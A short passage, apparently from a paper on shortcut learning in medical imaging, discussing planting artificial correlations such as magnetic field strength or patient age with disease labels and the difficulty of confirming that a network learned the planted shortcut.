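The concept in such a test is real, and only its correlation with the disease is artificial. Brown and colleagues did something similar when they strengthened the correlation between age and pleural effusion. It is harder to confirm that the network learned the planted shortcut, because nobody can change the magnetic field strength of a finished scan and see how the score changes. A drop in accuracy on balanced data is good evidence of a shortcut, but the selected patients may differ in other ways, and the network may have learned one of those differences instead.
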